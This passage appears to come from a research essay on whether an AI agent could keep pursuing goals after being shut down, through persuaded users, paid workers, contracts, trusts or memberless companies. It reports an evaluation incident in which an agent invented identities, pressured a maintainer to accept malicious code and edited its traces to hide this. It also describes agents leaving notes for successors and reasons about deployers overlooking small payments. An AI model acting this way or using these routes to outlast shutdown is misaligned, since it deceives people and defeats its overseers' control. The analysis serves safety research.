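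The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly couldn't spot the false ones. An agent could therefore persuade people with false claims, but their later support would be unreliable because they might change their minds once someone checked those claims.

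These results come from models that someone instructed to persuade, so they do not show that models try to recruit people for their own aims. The participants were also volunteers whom the researchers had paid to talk with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

### Getting someone to act once

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models talked to participants for about seven minutes about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or protecting trees. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants to sign without revealing that aim. To sign, participants had to enter their name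 and email address on a separate website. Compared with a control conversation, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The researchers found no correlation between how much the conversations changed opinions and how much they increased signing, either across the 15 conditions of the first experiment or across the eight persuasion strategies of the second. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

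Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. An agent looking for helpers would therefore do better to find people who already agree with it than to convert opponents. Its influence would then be harder to measure, because some of those people might have acted anyway.

The fourth experiment in the comparison with human persuaders involved real money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, relative to a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The gap is 14.7 pence in this revised version of the paper, but Jack Clark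 put it at 10.8 pence in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, when the first version came out in June.

Signing a petition or giving a few pence takes little effort or money, and both studies measured these actions straight after the conversation. But some single actions start something that continues without the person's attention. The people who signed petitions also agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, so a charity could keep asking them for help. A monthly donation by standing order would continue until the donor cancelled it. In such cases the agent needs to persuade someone only once, and the charity or the bank then acts as the carrier. Neither study tested recurring donations, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

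### What is left weeks or months later

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. Newer studies suggest that the effects of AI persuasion are less lasting, which would make it harder for an agent to leave convinced supporters behind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect on their opinions remained.

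In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 per cent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

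The effect of persuasion probably fades quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. If people lost 60 per cent of the effect every month, as the 2025 result might suggest, only about 1 per cent would remain after five months. The two studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough. An average change of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds for good. The second would be much more useful to an agent, because running a campaign takes a few committed people rather than thousands whose opinions moved slightly.

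Two smaller studies found no fading, but they followed people for only two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements with a neutral one, using about 50 participants. The gap between the two on its index of persuasion was 0.107 immediately afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later, although with so few participants the increase may be chance. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people, some of whom had conversations that encouraged them to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The difference in humility between this group and a control group barely changed over the next 14 days. A general habit of mind may last longer than a view on one policy, but it would be of little use to an agent trying to get people to pursue a particular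 goal.

There is less evidence on whether actions persist. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and asked how much of it they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. Sustaining a lasting arrangement would be harder than this test, in which the researchers supplied the money and asked participants to decide.

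Repeated conversations might sustain a persuasive effect. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset for studying this, records people discussing the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks. An agent could hold similar conversations in the weeks before shutdown, but it could not renew anyone's commitment afterward, so the follow-up results are the better guide to what happens then.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

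Some people have acted on behalf of an AI model for months without any researcher asking them to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and OpenAI restored the model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

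OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. By then the protesters had organised. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a formal campaign by "a global coalition of AI users and developers". Fortune (2026) reported that a host of a live podcast with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on air that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

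Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and the end of March 2026. About 11 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions. Posting peaked around the model's retirement and then gradually declined.

This is much more than anyone has produced in an experiment. These users campaigned for half a year, and at the start they helped to reverse a company's decision. But many of them could still use GPT-4o for most of that time, so they were not yet carrying on without it. Only the posts after 13 February come close to showing that users carried on without GPT-4o, and Wu's data end less than seven weeks later.

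The campaign also differs from a lasting arrangement in its aim. Its supporters mainly demanded that OpenAI keep GPT-4o running, and success would have meant more instances of the model. No one has identified a further goal of GPT-4o's that they were pursuing in its absence. An agent that inspired a similar campaign would have found a way to get people to restart it, which should be classed with copying.

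We can also explain why people joined the campaign to keep GPT-4o without assuming that the model planned it. Wu found that, among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or an established relationship, 29 per cent appealed to users' rights, and 28 per cent complained that nothing else was an adequate replacement. People have fought to save television programmes and local shops for similar reasons.

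One observation does suggest that GPT-4o had some part in the protest. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces a post by a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", saying that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o". GPT-4o may have urged its users to write, but it is equally possible that people who used it for all their writing used it for these messages too.

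Records of the conversations would help settle the matter. If GPT-4o often raised its own retirement before the user did, pressed people who showed no interest, or suggested what they should do once it was gone, that would be evidence of planning. Researchers would also need to compare it with other models, since any chatbot may produce a moving appeal when a distressed user asks for one. Lai and Wu studied public posts, which can show how attached people were but not what the model said to them.

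### Users who spread a persona's messages

In the spring of 2025, some users began posting long mystical texts that a chatbot had written, often signed with both a human name and an AI one. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) collects cases of what it calls "Spiral Personas", after a symbol that recurs in the texts. A persona is a character that a chatbot takes on and keeps up in conversation. According to the essay, these personas convinced their users to promote certain interests, including bringing out similar personas in other people's chatbots.

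The non-profit group CivAI reports in *Parasitic AI*, its summary of the findings, that the persona started a project in about 30 per cent of cases. The projects included manifestos and campaigns for AI rights. Users also pasted a persona's text into replies to other accounts so that two chatbots could converse through them, and one user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

The number of people involved is uncertain. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases on Reddit and guesses that the total is between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez found the cases by searching for them, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots have this effect.

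Here, unlike in the GPT-4o campaign, users passed on messages with their own content, and some of those messages could outlast the conversations that produced them. One reader asked whether some texts were meant to reach the training data of future models, and Lopez agreed. Another reader reported that a short text had brought back the same persona in models from several companies, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. If that is right, the users were spreading something close to the personality files discussed earlier, and each new persona would be a successor that could persuade more people.

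All of this could happen without a persona having a plan. Some chatbot texts happen to make people want to share them. Those texts will become more common and will prompt other chatbots to write in the same style, just as chain letters spread without having goals. In the essay, Lopez distinguishes parasites that emerge this way from parasites that act as agents. In the discussion, Lopez is unsure whether words such as "trying" apply to the personas, but leans towards thinking they do.

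Several readers preferred explanations that focus on the users. Some users may believe that the persona is conscious and want to help it, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. Others may be seeing their own half-formed ideas repeated in more impressive language. Lopez replied that many users also act from self-importance the chatbot has encouraged, and that the persona could behave like a parasite whatever their motives.

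Agreeing with users may be enough to produce such beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a flattering chatbot makes even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence confident in false beliefs. The effect persists when the chatbot can state only facts, and when users know that it tends to flatter. Lopez dates the first wave of personas to April 2025. According to Wu, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that same month and later withdrew it for being too flattering. The timing is consistent with flattery as a cause but does not prove it.

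### Pressure on a software maintainer

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, provides much better evidence of planning. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

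In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there.

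The agent chose whom to approach, adapted when it met resistance and concealed what it was doing, without being told to deceive anyone. The evidence of a plan therefore comes from the agent's own actions rather than from the behaviour of enthusiastic users. But according to AISI, the plan served the exercise the agent had been set, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to influence events after its run.

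The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs without this mistake. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people it contacted were real.

The agent only needed the maintainer to approve the code. If the maintainer had approved it, the code could have stayed in the project and run on other people's machines long after the test ended, even if the maintainer didn't share the agent's aim or remember the request. An agent that can get software running with one person's approval has much less need for loyal supporters.

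Another agent in the test influenced what happened after its run, but through other agents. It left public messages offering to work with agents on the same exercise, along with directions for reusing accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used them. This small but lasting arrangement was more successful than the attempt to persuade a human. If the later agents were instances of the same model, it is also close to an agent leaving notes for its successor.

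### Cheap to start, hard to rely on

An agent needs little computation to hold a conversation. A typical one in the opinion experiments required about six replies of 300 words each, and an agent could hold many at once. Getting people's attention is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for 14 minutes, and outside a study most people would not sit through a long argument from a stranger. An agent whose users already talk to it every day has a large advantage, as users' attachment to GPT-4o shows.

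After that, a supporter needs no money from the agent, but people lose interest. If a supporter has an 80 per cent chance of remaining active each month, the formula used earlier implies that they will complete four months of activity on average (0.8/0.2). A group of such people would keep its size only if each recruited a new supporter about once every four months. The persona texts encourage such recruitment, but nobody has measured how many new users each one brings in. Some users also leave abruptly. One reader of Lopez's essay described being absorbed in such a persona from April until about late June 2025, and then coming out of it.

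Supporters also change the goal. Many posts about GPT-4o argued for the rights of users in general or for limits on the power of AI companies. A person who joined for those reasons might be satisfied with better rules for retiring models, even if GPT-4o never returned. An agent that is still running could notice such a change and argue against it. After shutdown, its supporters will hear only from each other, critics, and other AI systems that may be just as persuasive.

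Although persuasion is unreliable, it is not easy to undo. Nobody keeps a list of the people an agent has convinced, and the few who stay convinced may be hard to tell apart from people who reached the same view on their own. But an agent that wanted a particular task done every month would have little reason to rely on them, and might prefer to pay someone.

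## Can an agent pay people to act after it has stopped?

Paid workers don't have to share an agent's aim. Suppose an agent wants someone to put up a poster each month about protecting trees in a park. A worker who doesn't care about trees will do it as well as a supporter would, as long as the money arrives. But after shutdown, the agent can't do any of the things an employer normally does while work is under way.

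### From funds to payment

The founders of RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened on 1 February 2026, built it for AI agents that need people to do physical tasks. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It can message someone directly or post a job for people to apply for. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo that records the time and place. The site holds the money in escrow until the agent accepts the proof, then pays the worker.

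Before shutdown, the agent with the posters could set aside funds, choose a worker and write instructions, but all three could fail later. The deployer can freeze or spend money in any account it controls, so only money already sent to the worker or an escrow service is out of its immediate reach. The worker may move away, and nobody will look for a replacement. If the park closes for repairs, the worker will have nobody to ask whether another park would do.

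Checking the work and releasing the payment are harder still, because both happen after each job, when the agent has already stopped. The agent must either skip these steps or arrange for a person or another system to do them.

### When nobody answers

The simplest way for an agent to do this is to pay in advance. The payment then doesn't depend on anything that happens after the agent stops, but the worker can keep the money and do nothing. An established business is a safer choice than a stranger because failing to deliver would hurt its reputation if somebody noticed.

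Escrow protects both sides as long as the client responds. If the client goes silent, the outcome depends on the platform. Under the terms of Cheddify, a small freelance platform, an hourly invoice counts as approved if the client doesn't dispute it in time. TinyHumans, another small marketplace, lets the worker claim the money after a set period. Buyers on AgentMarket have seven days after work is submitted to open a dispute. Upwork, a larger platform, announced a rule in its *2020 Terms of Service Updates* (2020) for releasing money on some contracts when the client fails to send the required instructions within 48 hours.

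Rules that treat a client's silence as approval protect workers whose clients disappear. Under the same rules, people who work for a stopped agent would also get paid. A dishonest worker could submit poor work and wait for payment, since the agent would never object.

If payment requires the agent's approval, an honest worker may go unpaid after the agent stops. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, tells hirers to review the proof, approve the work and then release the money. If the agent has stopped, the money may not be released unless the deployer or the platform steps in, and a worker who hasn't been paid for one task is unlikely to do another. On BNTY, a marketplace that settles payments on a blockchain, the money for an expired task goes back to whoever funded it, less a 2.5 per cent fee, as long as no submissions are awaiting review. A refund would end the agent's arrangement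 and return most of the money to its deployer.

Jobs on these services also last only days or weeks. A five-year arrangement would probably need a new job every month, and a stopped agent cannot post one. A scheduled script could, but then the arrangement would also depend on a server.

A program could check the work if the proof is simple enough. It might approve any photo whose recorded time and location match the instructions, then tell the escrow service to pay. If the program is a smart contract, it could even hold the funds itself. But because the program checks only the photo, a worker could put up the poster, photograph it, take it down again and still be paid. The program might also reject honest work because a phone recorded the wrong location. A different AI model with a short checklist could judge the photo more carefully, but somebody would have to keep paying for it.

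People can check things that programs can't. On KlawWorker, where AI agents hire people, workers can ask the platform's staff to review work that an agent has rejected. The staff may pay the worker, return the money to escrow or split it. This procedure covers rejected work, not agents that have stopped responding, but it shows that a platform can judge work without relying on the client.

### Who was hiring on RentAHuman?

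*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about this kind of hiring. On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 job postings publicly visible on RentAHuman. The median price was $25 per worker, and 91.7 per cent of the postings allowed remote work.

Of the 303 postings, 99 (32.7 per cent) came through software rather than the website. Fifty-two of these used the site's API, an interface for other programs, and 47 used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

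A programmatic channel does not prove that an autonomous agent posted the job. A person can use an API key directly, and an agent connected through MCP may ask a person to approve each step. Conversely, an agent using an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and several reused nearly identical titles. These are good signs of automation, but a person running a short script would leave the same ones.

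Journalists have found plenty of human involvement. Becher relays a WIRED reporter's complaint that the founders of AI start-ups were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their companies. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* noted that humans often appeared to be setting up or testing the jobs. The site claimed more than 81,000 workers but only about 80 active agents in its first days, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*.

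Another WIRED story, summarised by Semafor, gives a better example of an agent hiring on its own initiative. An agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was low and paid a person to deliver more. The organisers presumably wanted this, and the agent was still active when the beer arrived.

It is also unclear how much work people did. Mehta and Deshkumar write that workers had wholly or partly filled 295 of the 303 postings, but their breakdown lists 168 postings as open and 50 as cancelled. The figure of 295 makes sense only as a count of places, since one posting can hire hundreds of people. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total, so 295 would be about 2.4 per cent of them. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures for each channel imply an even lower overall rate of 0.8 per cent.

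The study's text gives a total of 50,953 applications, but the figures for the separate channels add up to 29,953. Either total is more than a hundred times the number of places filled.

Thirty-seven postings were marked as completed, but 35 of these showed no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients often get work for nothing in this way. One trial isn't enough to show this, and some clients may simply have closed postings they no longer needed. Workers who have had this experience have good reason to ask for money first, so an agent arranging work for after its shutdown would be more likely to have to pay in advance.

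Some jobs depended on a running program even after the worker had finished. In one set of postings, workers had to phone an organisation such as a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. Some of these addresses pointed to the machine where the program that posted the jobs seemed to be running. If someone switched off that program, a worker could still make the call, but nothing would receive the answer.

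Workers usually could not tell whether their client was a person or a program. The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. A worker who doesn't know that the client is a program is unlikely to suspect that it has stopped. Somebody must still own the account, however. The terms of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, cover access "by automated means" but require an adult with authority to accept them. That requirement does not settle whether hiring someone through such an account legally binds anyone.

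Platforms could screen the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to detect signs such as shared passwords, requests to create accounts and contact outside the platform. The rules flagged 52 postings, and the researchers judged only one harmless. That result may be too optimistic, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same postings. Their count is also hard to check, since the six types of abuse they describe account for only 35 postings. The rules are designed to detect fraud, so a monthly request to put up a poster about trees would probably pass all seven.

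RentAHuman has grown since February. In March, Becher reported about 590,000 workers and 11,300 active postings, and one of the founders said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed. The postings figure may count places rather than postings, as Mehta and Deshkumar concluded about a similar number on the site's home page. The founders were still correcting payment errors by hand. The home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles and invites people as well as agents to "hire humans for any task". More profiles make it easier to find someone near the park, but they don't ensure that anyone checks the work.

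### An AI manager with people behind it

Some agents have managed employees for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told an agent called Luna to open a store there. SFist (2026) reports that Luna, which then ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a company credit card and instructions to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but scheduled no staff.

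Luna had already recruited people by then. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes how Luna posted job listings and interviewed candidates by phone. Luna also found painters on the review site Yelp, phoned them with instructions and paid them after the job. Fortune (2026) reports that at a café Andon Labs runs in the same way, an agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, held interviews and made offers.

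Most of the security of these jobs came from people. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Andon Labs committed to rent of $7,500 a month and obtained the permits. The company also formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that Andon Labs staff handle personnel matters and sort out wages when Luna cancels a shift. If Andon Labs switched Luna off, it would still employ the workers but could give them different work.

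Even while running, Luna was poor at monitoring its employees. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, but Luna had lost track of the handbook. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder.

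Luna acted only after people intervened. Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was right for the job. Luna first recommended a warning, then agreed to dismissal after further prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity".

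Luna gives a more favourable account of its independence in *On Running a Real Business*, a post in its own name. It says that it makes most of its decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. This may be accurate for decisions about stock and prices, but the late employee's case suggests that an agent can fail to notice that it needs help.

A profitable shop could pay its own staff, so an agent would not need to set money aside for wages. Andon Market lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, and Luna calculated that the shop would need to take in about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed SFGate's report that the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast. Without Andon Labs' support, it would probably not keep its staff for long.

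In these cases, agents chose workers, gave them instructions and paid them, but no agent arranged to pay people for work after its own shutdown.

### Sixty payments of $25

At RentAHuman's median price of $25, one task a month for five years would cost $1,500 before fees. That is 1.5 per cent of the budget Andon Labs gave Luna, or about six days' rent on the shop. An agent with a payment account might well be able to set that much aside, but its deployer would be more likely to question a single payment of $1,500 than one of $25.

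The money buys 60 tasks only if someone keeps doing them. Suppose the agent hires one worker who has a 90 per cent chance of doing the task each month and quits after missing one. Over five years, that worker would complete about nine tasks on average. If the agent paid the whole sum in advance, each completed task would cost about $167. With a 99 per cent chance each month, the worker would complete about 45 tasks, at about $33 each. Escrow could save the money for the missed tasks, but someone would still have to hire a new worker.

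A worker has more reason to be honest if someone checks the work. Suppose each poster costs the worker $15 in time and travel, which leaves a gain of $10. A worker who skips the job and sends false proof saves the $15, but with probability q a checker notices, withholds that month's $25 and cancels all later payments. If honest work in the later months would be worth F to the worker, the expected loss from cheating is q × ($25 + F). The worker does better by being honest if this is more than $15.

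| Months left after this one | Value of those months to the worker (F) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | $590 | about 2.4% |
| 10 | $100 | 12% |
| 1 | $10 | about 43% |
| 0 | $0 | 60% |

Very light checking could keep a self-interested worker honest early on, when the worker has a lot of future income to lose, but the last few months need much closer checking. These figures are illustrative and assume that the worker knows the chance of detection and believes that the checker can stop the payments. If nobody checks, q is zero and cheating is profitable every month. Checking also doesn't help if the agent has paid all $1,500 in advance, because there is nothing left to withhold.

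The agent could arrange for a second worker to visit the park. Twelve of the postings that Mehta and Deshkumar studied asked for reconnaissance or verification, at a median price of $10. At that price, monthly checks would add $600, for a total of $2,100. Checking one month in five, at random, would add only $120 and would be enough until about the last five months.

But the second worker could also send false reports, or agree to share the $15 that the first worker saves by staying at home. Someone would have to read the reports, decide whom to believe, stop the payments if necessary and hire a replacement. A person able to do all that would cost more than $10 a visit, and might well notice that the client never replies.

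## Can contracts, companies or trusts hold an agent's goals in place?

Someone has to check the work of the person who puts up the posters, release the money and hire a replacement when one is needed. Trustees and company directors do this for people who have died or are no longer involved, and a court can make them do it properly. An agent that wanted the posters to keep going up might therefore look for a legal arrangement that obliges someone to manage the work.

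An AI agent cannot own property, make contracts or go to court in its own name because it is not a legal person, as humans and companies are. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman points out that an agent posting a task there cannot be a party to the resulting contract. The other party has to be the agent's developer, the platform or the company that owns the account. An agent can therefore leave a legal arrangement behind only if a legal person is a party to it.

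### Contracts made through software

Businesses were making contracts by computer long before language models existed. The main American statute on such contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that states can enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

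The Act calls a program an "electronic agent" if it takes actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. Its drafters treat such a program as a tool, and hold that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. Contract law normally requires an intention to be bound, which the drafters find in how people program and use the machine. They also attribute an electronic signature to the person behind the machine, for example when a computer sends a purchase order in its owner's name because stock has fallen to a set level.

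The drafters had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A court might one day excuse a deployer from a contract that nobody could have predicted, but that would not make the agent a party to it.

The Act has a special rule that lets individuals undo mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's machine. A customer who orders 1,000 items instead of 100, on a site that gives no chance to correct the error, can cancel the order by reporting the mistake promptly and returning the goods unused. When the machine makes the mistake, its owner usually has to rely on the general law.

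Suppose an agent working for a garden centre hires a printing firm, in the company's name, to put up a poster about the park's trees every month for two years at $25 a month. The company shuts the agent down after four months. The contract continues because the agent was never a party to it, so the printer still owes 20 posters and the company still owes $500. The printer can sue if the payments stop, but only the company can sue if the posters stop, and it may not know that any were due. Andon Labs would likewise still owe the rent on Luna's shop if it switched Luna off.

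The garden centre can cancel if the terms allow it, negotiate an end to the contract, or break it. Breaking it would be cheap, because courts usually award the other side its lost profit rather than order the work to go ahead. If each poster costs the printer $15 to put up, the printer's profit is $10 a month, so the garden centre could pay $200 in damages instead of $500 for posters it doesn't want, and the printer would be no worse off. The agent could have written in a heavy cancellation charge, but American courts generally refuse to enforce charges that are out of proportion to the likely loss.

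Neither party wants the posters for their own sake, so the contract serves the agent's goal only until someone at the company questions the $25 payment.

### The parts of a trust

In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary or, in some cases, a purpose. Unlike the printer, a trustee has a duty to pursue the aim itself.

Most American states base their trust law on the Uniform Trust Code, another model statute. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 402. Requirements for creation*, the settlor must have the capacity to create a trust and must show an intention to do so. The trust must have a definite beneficiary or be for charity, the care of an animal or another permitted purpose. The trustee must have duties to perform, and the sole trustee cannot also be the sole beneficiary.

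An agent cannot be the settlor. The Utah Legislature's *Section 402 Requirements for creation* calls for the same capacity as making a will, and the agent has no property to give, because the money in its payment account belongs to its deployer. If the deployer knew nothing about the trust, it also seems hard to argue that the deployer is the settlor and the agent merely signed on its behalf, as it would sign a contract. The rule on automated contracts protects people who have made a bargain with a machine, but a trust is normally a gift, and the settlor must intend to make it.

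An agent also cannot be the beneficiary, because *House Bill 111*, the New Mexico Legislature's bill to enact the Code, defines a beneficiary as "a person". It cannot be the trustee either, because a trustee holds the property in its own name, but it could advise a human trustee.

But people can fill all of these roles. An agent might persuade a supporter to put her own money into a trust, draft the document for her and suggest a trustee. This would be an ordinary trust, with a human settlor who had capacity and meant what she signed. She could take the money back unless the document made the trust irrevocable. Under the Code, which the Kansas Judicial Council sets out section by section, courts can also set aside trusts created through fraud, duress or undue influence. A supporter whom the agent had lied to might have a good case. It is less clear whether months of flattery by a chatbot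 would count as undue influence, since judges developed that idea for relatives, carers and advisers.

### A purpose with no beneficiary

Protecting trees may well count as a charitable purpose. A charitable trust can last indefinitely, and a state's attorney general can usually enforce it. Making as many paperclips as possible is not charitable, so an agent with that goal would need a human to create a noncharitable purpose trust, which serves a purpose and has no particular beneficiary.

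Courts traditionally distrusted such trusts because nobody had standing to complain if the trustee did nothing. The Code permits them within limits. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *501C.0409 Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, nobody can enforce such a trust for more than 21 years. The trust document can name a person to enforce it, and if it doesn't, a court can appoint one. The court can also decide that the trust has more property than its purpose requires.

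Some states have changed the 21-year limit. The Arizona Legislature's *14-10409* allows 90 years, and the Maine Legislature's *§409* and the Wyoming provision reproduced by FindLaw permit these trusts without the 21-year clause. Wyoming also lets a "trust protector", appointed in the trust document to oversee the trustee, enforce the trust. The Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 409* keeps the 21-year limit. After that, the trust ends and what is left goes where the document directs or, failing that, to the person who created the trust, if still alive. General rules on how long an owner can tie up property may still apply, but several states have relaxed or abolished those too, and South Dakota is well known for allowing perpetual trusts.

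The legal time limit affects the cost less than one might expect. The table shows how much money the trust would need at the start if the posters cost $300 a year, a professional trustee charges $2,000 a year, and the fund earns 4 per cent a year after inflation.

| How long the trust lasts | Posters only | Posters and trustee |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years | about $4,200 | about $32,300 |
| 90 years | about $7,300 | about $55,800 |
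| Indefinitely | $7,500 | $57,500 |

These figures are illustrative, but under any similar assumptions most of the money pays for the trustee. Adding the trustee multiplies the total by more than seven, while removing the 21-year limit raises it by less than 80 per cent. By comparison, sixty prepaid posters would cost $1,500.

Paying a trustee doesn't guarantee much effort, either. The person who enforces a purpose trust usually gains nothing when the trustee does the job well. Whoever will receive the leftover money stands to gain if the trustee spends less on the purpose, or if a court rules that the fund is too large.

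### How well founders control their trustees

Lawyers speak of the "dead hand" when people use wills and trusts to control property after their death. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young married tradesmen over the next 200 years. Both funds lasted the full term and together held several million dollars at the end. But apprenticeships declined during the nineteenth century, few tradesmen wanted the loans, and the managers found other uses for much of the money.

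Albert Barnes, an art collector who died in 1951, required his foundation to leave his paintings exactly where he had hung them, in a suburb of Philadelphia. The foundation later ran short of money, and in 2004 a judge allowed it to move the collection into the city. The new galleries reproduce his arrangement of the walls. Courts can also change a charitable trust's purpose under a doctrine called cy pres if that purpose has become impossible, impractical or wasteful, and they try to choose a new one close to the founder's own.

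Human founders have kept money together for centuries, but their detailed instructions have often been changed or dropped sooner. An agent would probably do worse, because a judge who has to adapt an old trust asks what the settlor wanted, and the settlor would be the supporter who signed the document. The agent's reasons for suggesting the trust would carry no weight of their own.

More advanced AI might prevent this kind of drift. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people could align an AI system with an institution's constitution and give it the power to enforce that constitution. They would store the original system's weights in several places and reload it to check that later versions had kept to its goals. The essay compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A trustee who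 has only a document can't consult the founder this way. But the proposal assumes AI far more capable than a poster-buying agent needs to be, and it works by running a stored model again, which would be copying if the founder were itself an AI agent.

### A company with nobody in it

A company is already a legal person, so an agent that controlled one would not need legal personhood of its own. As JURIST recounts, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined in 1986 a corporation that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

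Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, later worked out a more practical method that uses a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, have wide freedom to write its rules. Someone forms an LLC with herself as the only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a particular program's output, and then gives up her membership. If this works, the LLC has no members but can still own property and make contracts, and the program controls the company without owning anything itself.

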